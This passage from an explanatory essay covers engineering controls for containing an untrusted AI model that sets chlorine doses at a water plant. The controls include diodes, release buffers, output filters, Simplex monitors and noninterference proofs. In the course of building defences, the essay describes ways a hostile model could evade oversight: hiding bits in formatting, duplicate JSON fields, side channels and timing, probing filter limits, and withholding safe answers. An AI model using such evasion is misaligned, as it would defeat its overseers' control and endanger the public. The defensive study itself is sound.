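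They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, storing a year of outgoing data from 100,000 GPUs would take about €22.5 million worth of hard drives, which they estimate is under 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. They have not built the hardware. Their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits a second, some 2,500 times slower than the link it would have to serve, although other groups have built wardens that run at full speed. The design does not limit hidden messages going into the data centre, and it assumes there is no other route out.

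### Routes around the buffer

That last assumption is the subject of *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The study covers radio waves, sound, power cables, cooling water and hidden optical fibre, any of which could carry data past a perfectly timed buffer. It assumes a government-backed owner who may hide equipment inside the servers but wants to stay undetected, because being caught once would mean losing.

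MIRI aims to limit leaks to a few kilobits a second, not to stop them all. At that rate, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The method relies on the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which limits a channel's capacity C to B × log2(1 + S/N), where B is the range of frequencies available, S the signal's power and N the noise's power. The defender can reduce S with metal enclosures and filters, and increase N with jammers. Limiting a channel one gigahertz wide to one kilobit a second requires a signal less than a millionth as strong as the noise. MIRI's example design puts an enclosure around each group of eight server racks, with a jammer, sensors that detect unexpected signals, filters on the power cables and a gap in the cooling water to stop sound travelling along it. Inspectors make unannounced visits and take some of the hardware apart.

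The parts would cost about $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. Guards and inspections would be extra, and could easily cost more than the parts. If one rack in ten contained hidden equipment and inspectors could always find it, taking ten random racks apart would have a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent, chance of catching at least one. At MIRI's assumed price of $4 million a rack, destroying ten would cost $40 million. The study is based on three weeks of research, and nobody has built a prototype. MIRI is unsure what the power filters would cost in volume, and whether inspectors or a skilled hider would have the advantage.

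A leak of a few kilobits a second may be acceptable when the aim is to keep a huge model from leaving, but not for the water plant. Five kilobits a second is 432 million bits a day, compared with 96 bits a day in the chlorine settings, so a leak of that size would make the limit on the output irrelevant. Deterrence may also work less well on an AI system than on a government, because a system that needs to get only one message out might not care about being detected afterwards.

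### What the delay costs

A message that reaches the buffer at a random moment waits half the release interval on average, and a full interval at worst. This wait hardly matters for a daily report. If the buffer releases the report at seven every morning, the engineer gets it at the same time whether the model finished it at three or at five. A short delay is also acceptable in conversation. Cankaya and colleagues expect their device to hold packets for 10 to 100 milliseconds, which someone reading a chatbot's answer would be unlikely to notice.

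The delay is harder to accept for a chlorine setting that the buffer releases hourly. If a storm muddies the reservoir at 9:05 and the model sends a higher dose a minute later, the controller doesn't receive it until 10:00. This may be tolerable if treated water spends several hours in a storage tank before anyone drinks it. Letting the model mark messages as urgent and skip the wait would remove much of the buffer's benefit, because the model could again choose when its messages arrive. Connecting emergency alarms directly to the plant's own sensors is safer.

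Fast control loops cannot work with such waits. A controller that keeps a motor at a steady speed may correct it many times a second, using the latest reading each time. A late correction responds to an error that has since changed, so it can push the motor the wrong way and make the swings in speed larger. Releasing a message every 10 milliseconds would shorten the wait, but the filter would have to finish within that time, and a choice among 16 settings would then carry 400 bits a second instead of 4 an hour. The usual controller can run the fast loop while the AI system changes only the target speed, on a schedule slow enough for somebody to check each change.

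## How a fixed output filter decides what passes

The release buffer holds each chlorine setting while the output filter checks it. Designers of such filters can borrow from the cross-domain guard, a device that armed forces and governments put between networks with different levels of secrecy or trust. Engineers built the first guards in the late 1970s to remove secrets from data leaving classified systems, and one early guard had a person review outgoing email. Later guards automated the review and also checked incoming data to protect the receiving network. This second use is closer to the control placement at the water plant.

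### Inside a cross-domain guard

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes a guard as a network proxy that also filters data. The system around it blocks everything by default and passes only data that fits rules written in advance. Suppose the model sends its setting as a short structured message with a field named "dose" and the value 1.2.

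The guard first ends the protocol by extracting the message from its packets and discarding the packets, so their headers go no further. Next it parses the message, splitting it into fields and values according to a written format. It then compares these with a schema, a description of which fields may appear and what each may contain. A message with a field not listed in the schema fails, even if the field looks harmless. If everything fits, the guard writes a new message from the parsed values, forwards it and deletes the original.

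Documents and other complicated files need a more involved process, called content disarm and reconstruction. The guard takes a file apart, removes every element that breaks the file type's specification and builds a clean version from the rest. It treats any embedded files separately. The Centre recommends resetting the software after each session so that a malicious file can't leave anything behind for the next.

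A failed guard normally blocks all data until someone restores it. This is the right response when secrecy matters most, but a water plant still needs chlorine while the guard is down. Where availability matters most, the Centre suggests raising an urgent alert and switching to another method. At the plant, the controller could switch to a stored safe dose.

It is safer for the filter to delete a rejected message and log only a short code for the reason than to hold the message for review. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells organisations that import data by hand to quarantine anything that fails a check until somebody reviews it. If the messages came from a contained AI system, the system could reach that reviewer by writing one that was certain to fail.

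### Why rebuilding is stronger than inspecting

A simpler filter could inspect the message and forward the original if it found nothing wrong, but the original could contain hidden data. The texts "1.2", "1.20" and "01.2" all give the same number, as does "1.2" followed by spaces. By adding between zero and seven spaces, a model could send three extra bits past a filter that checked only the number. Rebuilding the message prevents this because the rebuilt version always has the same spacing.

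Inspection also fails when two programs read the same message differently. JSON, a common text format for structured data, does not reliably prevent a message from containing two fields with the same name. Some programs use the first and others the last. Suppose the model sends a message with two "dose" fields, the first set to 1.2 and the second to 9.0. A filter that reads the first field approves 1.2, but a controller that reads the second tries to dose at 9.0. A guard that rebuilds the message prevents this mismatch, because the new message contains only the value that the guard checked.

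NIST, the US standards agency, includes conversion to an "internal normalized format" in its catalogue of security controls. In guidance reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(24) Internal Normalized Format*, NIST rates this among the most effective ways to stop attacks and many kinds of data theft.

Rebuilding an output cannot remove the information in its values. The choice among 16 settings still carries four bits, and a rebuilt report still contains the words the model chose. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says there are "effectively unlimited" ways to hide data among valid data, so a guard that handles complex formats can reduce the capacity for leaks but is unlikely to eliminate it.

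Like the diode's receiving program, the guard's parser is exposed to malformed messages, and a bug in it could let the sender take over the guard. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes one response, which the company traces to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Software converts the data, and a separate chip verifies the result before transfer. If a malicious file takes over the software, the attacker still has to get past the chip. The split works best with a simple converted format, which the chip can check with a small circuit. Glasswall sells the conversion software, so it has a commercial interest in the design, but the reasoning does not depend on its product.

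### What a filter has to decide

Filters differ greatly in how hard their decisions are. The table below runs roughly from the easiest decision to the hardest.

| Decision | Example at the water plant | What engineers need | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the message on a list? | One of 16 settings | A tiny circuit or a few lines of code | A bad choice from the list |
| Is the number in range? | Any dose from 0.5 to 2.0 mg/L | Two comparisons | A bad dose, or data hidden in extra decimals |
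| Does the message fit a formal grammar? | A status message in JSON | A parser generated from the grammar | Anything correctly formed |
| Is the message safe in the plant's present state? | A dose that keeps enough chlorine in the tank | A short calculation, reliable sensors and a correct model of the plant | Doses that are unsafe because the model or a sensor is wrong |
| Is the meaning of the text acceptable? | The 500-token report | A person or a learned text classifier | Hard to say in advance |

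A list of allowed settings is the easiest to check. If the buffer reduces each message to four bits, there are 16 possible patterns, one for each setting, so no message can be invalid. A range check is almost as simple, but each extra decimal place lets a message carry more information. With six decimals, there are about 1.5 million doses between 0.5 and 2.0, so each choice can carry about 20.5 bits instead of four. The filter should round the number before passing it on to limit this.

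A formal grammar is a set of rules for building valid messages. Three patterns cover the 16 settings: a 0, a point and a digit from 5 to 9; a 1, a point and any digit; or exactly 2.0. These give 5 + 10 + 1 = 16 messages, so this grammar is as strict as the list. The grammar of JSON is much looser and accepts a dose of 9.0, or any text in a comment field.

Grammars of that size still fit on a chip. *Protecting Networks with Intelligent Diodes* (Dahlstrom and Taylor, 2022) describes a one-way device that does all its filtering in a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. Dahlstrom's company sells the device. It filters a packet in under a microsecond when it only has to read the header. For the full JSON format, an automated process turned about 325 grammar rules into a 689-state machine that changes state as it reads each byte.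 This prototype takes about 45 clock cycles per byte, or around 575 microseconds for a 1,600-byte network frame. That is slow for a busy network but fast enough to check one chlorine setting an hour.

The automated process covers only the form of a message. Dahlstrom and Taylor had to add handwritten functions to check what the values mean. For example, the JSON grammar allows two "dose" fields, so one of these functions rejects them.

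Relationships between fields are easy to miss. For example, a message's count field might be set to three when the message lists five sensor readings. In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake*, a guide from the US defence research agency DARPA, Bratus requires a format's description to declare every such relationship. He warns that an assumed but unchecked relationship "will be acted on at some point by some code", and will probably help an attacker.

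Government rules concentrate on checks that a machine can make exactly. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, GCSB, requires the government's more highly classified systems to validate all data passing through a content filter. Its examples include checking that numeric fields contain only numbers, other fields use a defined set of characters, content has an acceptable length, and structured documents match a strict schema. These checks all concern form, so a report could pass every one and still recommend a dangerous dose.

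A rule about the plant's state can be much simpler than a filter that judges the meaning of text, because the rule applies arithmetic to a few numbers. Nobody can write a complete list of harmful reports, and a learned text classifier is a large program that engineers can't verify by testing every input.

### Safe settings in an unsafe order

A range check passes all 16 chlorine settings, since each could be right at some time. To see how they can go wrong together, suppose that treated water waits in a well-mixed tank before it reaches the town, and that new water replaces a quarter of the tank every hour. Dirt in the new water uses up some of its chlorine, an amount that engineers call the chlorine demand. Let c be the chlorine in the tank, u the dose and d the demand, all in milligrams per litre. An hour later, the tank contains

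c′ = 0.75c + 0.25(u − d).

If u is smaller than d, the new water also uses up chlorine already in the tank. These figures are invented, and a real tank would need a more detailed model. Suppose the engineers want to keep c at or above 0.5.

On a clear day, d is 0.3, and a steady dose of 1.2 keeps the tank at 0.9. If the model then sends 0.5 for three hours, the tank falls to 0.725, then 0.594, then 0.495. Every setting is on the list, but the third takes the tank below the limit.

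One response is a rate limit, which stops the dose from changing by more than 0.2 an hour. The model can still move down through 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 to 0.5, but the tank falls below the limit after five hours instead of three, so staff have longer to notice. The rate limit also slows justified changes, because raising the dose from 1.2 to 2.0 in a storm would take four hours.

A rate limit does nothing if the dose stays the same while the water changes. Suppose a storm raises the demand to 1.0 and the model keeps sending 1.2. The difference u − d is now 0.2, the same as when the model sent 0.5 on a clear day, so the tank again falls to 0.495 in three hours.

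Engineers can read through 16 settings, but a day of hourly choices has 16^24, or about 8 × 10^28, possible sequences. They need a rule that makes every sequence safe without examining each one. If the highest demand they expect is 1.5, the filter can accept a setting only when the tank would still hold at least 0.5 after an hour of water that dirty:

0.75c + 0.25(u − 1.5) ≥ 0.5, which simplifies to u ≥ 3.5 − 3c.

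With 0.9 in the tank, the filter accepts 0.8 or more, which is 13 of the 16 settings. With 0.7 in the tank it accepts only 1.4 or more, and with 0.5 in the tank it accepts only 2.0. The model's attempt to send 0.5 on the clear day would have failed in the first hour.

The check needs a multiplication, a subtraction and a comparison. If the tank's sensor reports values from 0.00 to 3.00 in steps of 0.01, the 301 possible readings and 16 settings give 4,816 combinations, and a computer can test them all in a moment. The filter has to get the reading directly from the plant, so it belongs on the controller's side of the diode. If the model supplied the reading, it could send a false value of 1.0 and the filter would accept any setting.

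The check must also cover any setting that the release buffer repeats. In the storm, the buffer would repeat the 1.2 setting, which may no longer be safe. If a repeated setting fails the check, the controller should use a safe dose of its own.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have long combined an untrusted proposal, a check and a safe fallback. Lui Sha and his colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute developed this approach in the 1990s as the Simplex architecture, partly so that engineers could try new control software on running equipment. Engineers now use the broader term runtime assurance for such methods. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler backup that used the control laws of the older 747.

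A Simplex system has an unverified advanced controller, a simple, verified backup controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. At the water plant, the AI model is the advanced controller, and the backup is a fixed dose of 2.0. Before each change, the monitor predicts the state the plant would reach under the proposed setting. If the backup could still keep the plant safe from that state, the monitor lets the proposal through. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

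The guarantee comes from an invariant, a condition that stays true at every step if it is true at the start. The invariant here is that the tank holds at least 0.5. It remains true after an hour under the backup, because c′ is then at least 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × (2.0 − 1.5) = 0.5. It also remains true after an hour under the model, because the monitor accepts only settings that preserve it. If the tank starts at 0.5 or more, it stays at or above 0.5 under all 8 × 10^28 daily sequences. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so it applies whether the model is broken or brilliant and hostile.

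In most systems, the monitor has to act well before the safety limit. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, ten metres from a wall, has not crashed yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. The monitor must therefore keep the car within the smaller set of positions and speeds from which the brakes can still stop it. Finding that set is usually the hard part of the design. At the water plant, however, this set is the same as the safe region, because the backup dose can hold the tank at exactly 0.5.

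Because the monitor is designed for the worst case, the plant uses 0.3 mg/L more chlorine than it needs on clear days. Demand on those days is 0.3, so a steady dose of 0.8 would be enough to hold the tank at 0.5. The lowest steady dose that the monitor allows is 1.1, which keeps the tank at 0.8. Engineers could reduce the excess by measuring how cloudy the incoming water is and assuming a lower demand on clear days, but the guarantee would then depend on another sensor.

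The guarantee also depends on the formula for the tank being right. If a severe storm raised the demand to 1.8, even the backup could not hold the limit, and a tank at 0.5 would fall to 0.425 within an hour. The formula would also be wrong if the town used twice as much water as usual, so that new water replaced half the tank in an hour. With 0.9 in the tank, the monitor would still accept a dose of 0.8, and if the demand then reached the planned maximum of 1.5, the tank would fall to 0.10. A hostile model could save its lowest permitted doses for a period of heavy water use. In both cases the proof is still valid, but the plant no longer matches its assumptions.

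In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2020), Phan and colleagues applied Simplex to learned controllers. They put a neural network in charge of a ground rover crossing a field of obstacles and of an artificial pancreas, each with a verified backup controller. Traditional Simplex systems left the backup in control once it had taken over, but this version could return control to the network when this was safe, and could retrain the network after it had proposed something unsafe. Retraining makes sense for a rover because the backup then has to take over less often. In a containment design, retraining would create a return path, because the AI system would learn from each rejection where the filter's limits are.

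A simple fallback can also be useful when nobody foresaw the fault. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports one engineering consultant's recollection of a test of a $5 million underwater vehicle. Engineers had extended the vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. After the third obstacle it went off course, and its kill switch stopped it. The vehicle was in a controlled environment where stopping was safe, but stopping a chlorine pump would leave the town's water untreated, so the plant's fallback has to keep dosing.

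### Rules that do not adapt

The AI system must not be able to change the filter's rules. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises administrators never to configure a cross-domain system while it is operating, and to make changes over a separate connection or from the more trusted side. They should also divide the work so that no one person can alter the whole system. At the water plant, an engineer could store the rule on a chip that accepts changes only through a socket inside a locked cabinet.

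Because the rule is fixed, the engineers who tried all 4,816 combinations don't have to repeat the tests unless somebody changes the rule or the hardware. It also matters less if the model works out the rule. A model that receives readings from the plant could find the threshold by trial and error and then always choose the lowest dose allowed, but the invariant already covers that behaviour. A list of forbidden words doesn't offer this protection, because a model that learned the list could say the same thing in other words. The Centre warns that word filters alone will not stop deliberate leaks.

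A fixed rule does not adjust when conditions at the plant change. If the town starts taking water from a dirtier river, where the demand can reach 1.8, the filter will go on applying a limit calculated for 1.5, and nothing inside it will reveal the mistake. Conversely, if an outbreak of disease calls for 2.5 mg/L, the filter will reject that dose because it is not on the list, and staff will have to set it by hand. To change the rule, they would need to put the plant on its backup dose, load the new version, repeat the tests and restart the filter.

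Real guards change more often than this. The Centre tells administrators to install software patches and new malware signatures as soon as possible, because attackers keep finding new methods. Dahlstrom and Taylor's device has an extra network port through which operators can load new checking circuits as threats change. This is convenient when the attackers are outside, but anyone who reached the port could replace the filter. A fixed circuit with the port disconnected would be better for containment. A filter for 16 settings loses little by not being updated, because it has no list of known attacks to keep current.

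People can still change a fixed rule, and the AI system may influence them. If the filter rejects a third of the model's proposals and the water has been fine for months, staff will be tempted to relax the limit. They should base that decision on measurements of the plant, because many rejections may only mean that the model's proposals have been excessive.

### Keeping the checker independent

Two filters with the same bug will fail on the same message. NIST therefore calls for redundant filters that are independent of one another. According to the guidance in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, the filters must use different code and supporting libraries and run as separate processes. Its example is a pair of image filters that use JPEG libraries from different vendors.

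Some companies are applying the same idea to AI. In March and April 2026, Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including telecoms, defence, banking and car-making. A telecoms architect told them that AI-generated code and AI-generated guardrails must come from separate systems, just as programmers should not be the only people to test their own work. Otherwise, he said, "you test what you implemented and not what you should". A practitioner in educational technology described checking one language model's output with another, and one in financial analytics used several models in a similar way.

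These interviews are evidence of what experienced people recommend, but they do not measure how many errors a separate checker catches. Bosch and colleagues chose their interviewees for variety, but the sample leans towards large organisations and people in technical roles. They used an AI model to help summarise and code the interviews, but took quotations from the original transcripts. They report that containment is expensive because it can require duplicate models and extra infrastructure, and that organisations with weaker requirements spend less on it.

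Two language models from different companies can make the same mistake, perhaps because they learned from much of the same text. A rule such as u ≥ 3.5 − 3c shares no training data with the model it checks, but its independence also depends on where its numbers came from. If the engineers had used the same model to estimate the highest chlorine demand from old records, and its estimate had been 1.0 instead of 1.5, the rule would have become u ≥ 3.0 − 3c. With 0.9 in the tank, the filter would then accept all 16 settings. It would be working as designed when it passed a dose of 0.5 during a storm with a demand of 1.5, which would take the tank to 0.425 in an hour.

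## What the assembled design can guarantee

Together, the diode, buffer and filter support several guarantees, each with its own assumptions. The strongest applies to the monitoring placement, in which readings leave the water plant and nothing comes back. The chlorine controller then behaves exactly as it would if the AI system did nothing, a property computer scientists call noninterference.

### Deleting one party from the history

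*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) introduced noninterference. The paper models a system as a machine with a state, users and commands. Each command can change the state, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. One group of users does not interfere with another if, for every possible history of commands, the second group would see the same output if the machine ran again from the same starting state with all the first group's commands removed.

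In symbols, let w be a history, P(w) the same history without the first group's commands, and out(w) what the second group sees at the end. Noninterference means that

out(w) = out(P(w)) for every w.

Suppose the plant sends a chlorine reading at 9:00, the model starts a long calculation at 9:10, staff raise the dose at 9:20, and the model tries to send a message at 9:30. If the link works, the plant's screens and instruments show the same thing at 9:40 as they would if the model's two actions were deleted. Noninterference, like the diode, is one-way, because deleting the plant's actions would remove the readings from the model's side.

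The definition covers more than messages. If the model's computer acknowledged each packet, deleting the acknowledgements would stall the plant's sending proxy, a change visible to the plant, so the acknowledgements would fail the test. Lampson's trick with file locks would fail in the same way. The definition also doesn't depend on what the first group wants or how clever it is, so it needs no revision when the plant installs a more capable model.

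### A proof for one link

For a single link from the plant to the AI system, with no other connection, the proof is short. Let x be the state of the plant and its computers, and y the state of the model's computer. The proof needs three facts:

- What the plant's staff and instruments see depends only on x.
- A plant action changes x in a way that depends only on x and the action. It may also send a reading, which changes y.
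- A model action changes only y.

Storms and sensor noise count as plant actions, so they occur in both versions of the history.

The proof compares the full history, one step at a time, with the version that leaves out the model's actions. At the start, x is the same in both. Suppose x is still the same after some number of steps. If the next action is the plant's, it appears in both versions and changes x in the same way. If it is the model's, it appears only in the full history and changes y but not x. Either way, x still matches, so it matches after any number of steps. Since the plant observes only x, it observes the same thing in both versions.

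Rushby's *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (1992) gives a general form of this argument, the unwinding theorem. It reduces a claim about every possible history to three conditions on single actions, which correspond to the three facts above. Engineers can therefore establish the claim by checking single actions instead of every history, which would be impossible.

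Because of the diode, a model action changes only y. The fact about plant actions is easier to overlook. If the plant's sending proxy checks that the receiving equipment is switched on before it transmits, the proxy's behaviour depends on y. A model that could switch the equipment off and on could then signal to the plant without sending a packet. The $70 diode that Story and den Besten built avoids this problem because the sender's equipment receives only its own reflected light.

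"No other connection" is a large assumption. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledged that users can presumably get information outside the system, but did not try to describe how. If an operator reads the model's screen and then turns a dial, the model's action has changed x by a route that the proof leaves out. If engineers added the operator to the description, the third fact would be false and the proof would fail.

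### The second link makes a loop

In the control placement, dose settings enter the plant through a second diode. A model action can now change x, so noninterference fails. Suppose the tank holds 0.9 mg/L on a clear day and the controller is dosing at 1.2. If the model sends 2.0, the tank rises to 1.1 within an hour instead of staying at 0.9, and the plant's own sensor can detect the difference.

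This failure is unavoidable because the model must affect the plant to control the dose. Both diodes still work perfectly, but together they form a loop, and only the filter restricts what the model can do to the controller.

A weaker property might still be worth proving: that the model can affect the controller only through the filter. This turned out to be difficult to state precisely. Rushby explains why the original definition cannot express it as three rules: the model may affect the filter, the filter may affect the controller, and the model may not affect the controller. The definition deletes all the model's actions, so the last rule also forbids effects that pass through the filter.

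Dropping the last rule and letting influence pass freely along the chain does not help either. Rushby proved that policies of that kind are exactly those that a set of security levels can express, with information moving only upward or staying at the same level. Information in the loop moves from the plant to the model, then to the filter and back to the plant, so all three must share one level and the policy permits every flow among them.

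The solution, which Rushby credits to Haigh and Young, is to delete fewer actions. Suppose the model sends 2.0 at 9:37, the filter releases that setting at 10:00, the model sends 0.5 at 10:20, and staff look at the controller at 10:30. The revised definition deletes only the 10:20 message, because the filter did not act between then and 10:30. If staff would see the same thing at 10:30 with or without that message, the model has not bypassed the filter.

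This property holds however poor the filter is, even if it forwards every message unchanged. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts the body of each message but leaves the header readable so that the network can deliver it. The policy requires everything to pass through either the encryption unit or the route for headers, but he calls what those two parts must do "a separate problem". The revised definition would also allow the filter to reveal that the first message arrived at 9:37, so the release buffer needs its own argument.

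*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a guide to how developers could justify deploying a powerful AI system, makes the same division. It says that an argument from isolation has to establish that the system can affect the world only through a few intended channels, and that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome by using them. Diodes and noninterference proofs support the claim about channels. In the control placement, all the evidence about outcomes has to come from the filter and the plant.

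### How much information a list allows

The filter can limit the amount of information in each message. If it allows only N possible messages, a reader can tell at most N cases apart. Learning k bits requires telling 2^k cases apart, one for each string of k zeros and ones, so k is at most log2(N).

For the water plant, this gives the earlier figures of 4 bits an hour (96 a day) for the settings and about 8,300 bits for a 500-token report.

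These are limits on what a model could send if it used every message equally often. A model that picked 1.2 nine times out of ten, and divided the remaining tenth equally among the other 15 settings, would convey only about 0.86 bits an hour on average. A hostile model would have no reason to be so predictable, so a containment argument should use the full 4 bits. That limit holds however the model behaves, provided the filter rebuilds each message and the buffer removes any signal in the timing.

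Whether 96 bits a day is a small amount depends on what is being sent. Sending a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, through the chlorine settings would take about 32 million years, but sending a 128-bit encryption key would take 32 hours. The recipient would have to see the settings, but the plant logs them, and many people may be able to read the logs.

Limiting the number of bits does not limit the harm they can do. A single bit is enough to choose between a dose of 0.5 and a dose of 2.0. The information bound limits how much secret information can leave the AI system, but the plant's safety needs a separate argument.

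### How likely it is that a harmful choice exists

A different bound, on harm, uses the same count of messages. Suppose there are N permitted messages, each with a probability of at most p of being harmful. In the worst case, the model will find and send a harmful message if the list contains one, so the plant is safe only if none of the N messages is harmful.

For two messages A and B,

P(A or B is harmful) = P(A) + P(B) − P(both are harmful),

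which is at most P(A) + P(B). Adding further messages one at a time gives a total of at most Np. Mathematicians call this the union bound. It does not require the messages to be independent, which is helpful here because a mistake about one chlorine setting probably applies to its neighbours as well.

With N = 16 and p = one in a million, the chance that the list contains a harmful setting is at most 16 × 0.000001, or 1.6 in 100,000. This bound holds however capable or hostile the model is, provided the model cannot make a harmless setting harmful. But engineers must establish p separately, and a value as low as one in a million is hard to support. By experiment alone, they would need about three million trials of a setting without any harm, which would take about 340 years at one trial an hour. In practice, the figure would have to come mainly from an analysis of the plant, and would be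 no more reliable than that analysis.

The bound also depends on what engineers are uncertain about. Suppose they worry that a setting might slowly corrode the pipes. Whether it does is the same every hour, so the bound for a year is still 1.6 in 100,000. If the danger instead depends on each hour's conditions, there is a new risk every hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the bound rises to about 14 per cent, even though p is still one in a million.

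The bound fails if the harm lies in a sequence of settings. For example, three hours at 0.5 can take the tank below its limit although one hour does not. Engineers must then count whole days of settings, of which there are 2^96, or about 8 × 10^28. Multiplying by one in a million gives about 8 × 10^22, which is useless as a bound because no probability can exceed 1. To get back to 1.6 in 100,000, engineers would have to know that each sequence had a chance of less than about 2 in 10^34 of being harmful, and no evidence could support such a number. The Simplex rule for the tank works here because its proof applies to each step, so engineers don't have to count the sequences.

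The bound is much weaker for free text. There are 10^2500 possible 500-token reports, so the bound is informative only if p is smaller than one in 10^2500.

*How to safely use an optimizer*, a 2024 forum post, proposes a way to keep the bound useful for large sets of outputs by making most of them unavailable at random. Suppose a powerful but untrustworthy system searches for designs, and of the trillion that would be good enough for some purpose, 1,000 are secretly dangerous. The engineers choose a random formula that assigns every design to one of a billion numbered bins, and they accept only designs in bin zero. Each dangerous design has a one in a billion chance of landing there, so by the union bound, the chance that any of them does is at most one in a million. About 1,000 good-enough designs should remain, and the chance that none does is at most one in 1,000. To check an answer, the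 engineers only need to run the formula and test whether the design is good enough.

The proof is sound if dangerous designs are rare among the good-enough ones, and if the engineers can choose a number of bins between the number of dangerous designs and the number of good-enough ones. The post offers no definite way to choose the number of bins. Reducing it when the system finds no answer could be very dangerous, because a deceptive system might withhold a safe answer until the engineers had reduced it enough to allow a harmful one.

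A reader of the post objected that dangerous outputs are usually common, even without a malicious scheme, because most plans omit some necessary precaution. In the reader's example, an AI system writes a plan for cancer research that uses a cloud database, nobody changes the database's default password, and outsiders break in and copy the AI system. The author replied that ordinary security measures should deal with such accidents, and that the method suits only tasks for which most good-enough answers are safe.

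This reply is reasonable, but it rules out most of the uses that would make the method attractive. It would not help the water plant either. With 0.7 in the tank, nine of the 16 settings could be unsafe, so a random selection from the list would probably include several of them.

### Properties and assumptions side by side

The table below lists what the assembled design can guarantee at the water plant. The integrity row applies only if the monitoring link is the sole connection. The other rows describe the loop with two links.

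| Property | Guarantee | Main assumptions | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Data crosses each diode one way only | No return fibre, no other connection, parts that are what they appear to be | Loops through the other link or through people |
| Integrity | Nothing the model does changes what the plant does | Direction, and a plant side that never responds to the state of the AI side | Advice that people act on, and any design with a link back |
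| Rate | The model sends at most 4 bits an hour through the settings | Fixed release times, one rebuilt message an hour, no side channels | The harm that those bits could do |
| Format | The controller receives only settings on the list | A correct filter that the model cannot change or bypass | Whether a setting suits the conditions |
| Plant safety | The tank never falls below 0.5 mg/L | A correct formula for the tank, a working sensor, demand of at most 1.5, a backup that works | Every other kind of harm, such as a burst pipe |

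Some failures break only one of the five guarantees in the table. If the chlorine sensor sticks, the safety guarantee fails, but the model still sends at most 4 bits an hour and the controller still receives only settings on the list. An ordinary network cable between the model's computer and the controller would break all five, because the model could then bypass the buffer and the filter. Inspecting the cables therefore probably deserves more effort than such a simple task seems to need.

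Plant safety is the only row about the water. The other four could all hold while the town drank badly treated water. They are still useful, partly because the safety proof depends on them. The filter's rule protects the tank only if every setting from the model passes through the filter.

### Why arrival and truth are different

A diode can guarantee that data does not flow backwards because it lacks the part that would carry data in that direction. No component has to work for the guarantee to hold, so there is still no path from the model to the plant if the power fails, the fibre breaks or the receiving computer catches fire.

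The design cannot guarantee delivery, because the sender, the transmitter, the fibre, the sensor and the receiving program all have to work at the same moment. Extra copies and repair packets can make a loss very unlikely, as they did in Story and den Besten's tests, but they cannot rule it out.

Noninterference also means that the sender cannot find out whether a message arrived. If the plant could tell whether the model's computer had received a reading, the model could change what the plant observed by switching the receiving program off and on. Any true confirmation of delivery would be a return path, however narrow. Under the full guarantee, readings can therefore be lost without the plant detecting it.

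If readings stop arriving, someone on the model's side can notice and telephone the plant. That call is also a return path. It carries little information, but the model could cause it deliberately by crashing the receiving program. To keep the integrity guarantee, staff should respond to the call only by checking the equipment, and not change the dose.

The diode can't guarantee that a reading is true. It carries a reading of 0.9 whether the tank holds 0.9 or 0.3. A digital signature would show that the reading came from the plant's equipment and that nobody altered it on the way, but the equipment could still be wrong.

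In the control placement, a false reading can defeat the safety rule without any help from the model. Suppose the tank holds 0.9 and the sensor sticks at that value just before a severe storm. The filter keeps accepting any dose of 0.8 or more. If the model sends 0.8 while demand is 1.5, the tank falls to 0.5 after one hour and 0.2 after two. Every message still travels in the right direction, arrives on time, has the right format and passes the filter's check. No improvement to the link could reveal the fault, but a second sensor of a different type probably would.

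### What formal verification covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a description of a system has a stated property, often with a computer checking each step. Goguen and Meseguer divided the work into four stages: finding out what the system's users need, writing those needs as a formal requirement, describing the system as a model, and proving that the model meets the requirement. They pointed out that only the proof is purely mathematical.

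At the water plant, the requirement is c ≥ 0.5, the formula for c′ describes the tank, and the proof is a few lines of algebra. If the highest expected demand used in the description were wrong, checking the algebra would not reveal the mistake.

Goguen and Meseguer also warned that a proof about a design is not enough. Someone has to show that the code matches the design, including low-level details such as how the computer handles interrupts and divides its memory. Their approach did not cover whether users are who they claim to be, what people can infer from information they are allowed to have, or what happens when equipment fails. All three matter at a plant with an AI system. For example, a model that receives only permitted readings might still infer when the operators change shifts.

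Commercial certificates can be extremely rigorous but very narrow. Fox Crypto (2023) wrote a security target for its Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode, a one-way optical connection from an upstream network to a downstream one. A security target sets out what evaluators have to examine, and this one aims at a version of EAL7, the highest assurance level in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Such a demanding evaluation is feasible because the device is simple. But a buyer still has to justify the software on both sides of the diode, the filter's rule, and the claim that no other cable joins the two networks.

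Proofs about software links must cover more, because the two sides may share a processor and memory. In *Proof of Separability*, Rushby (1982) developed a method for showing that each user of a shared computer sees only what a private computer could have shown. If a plant ran the filter on the same machine as other programs, engineers would need such a proof before treating the filter as a separate part.

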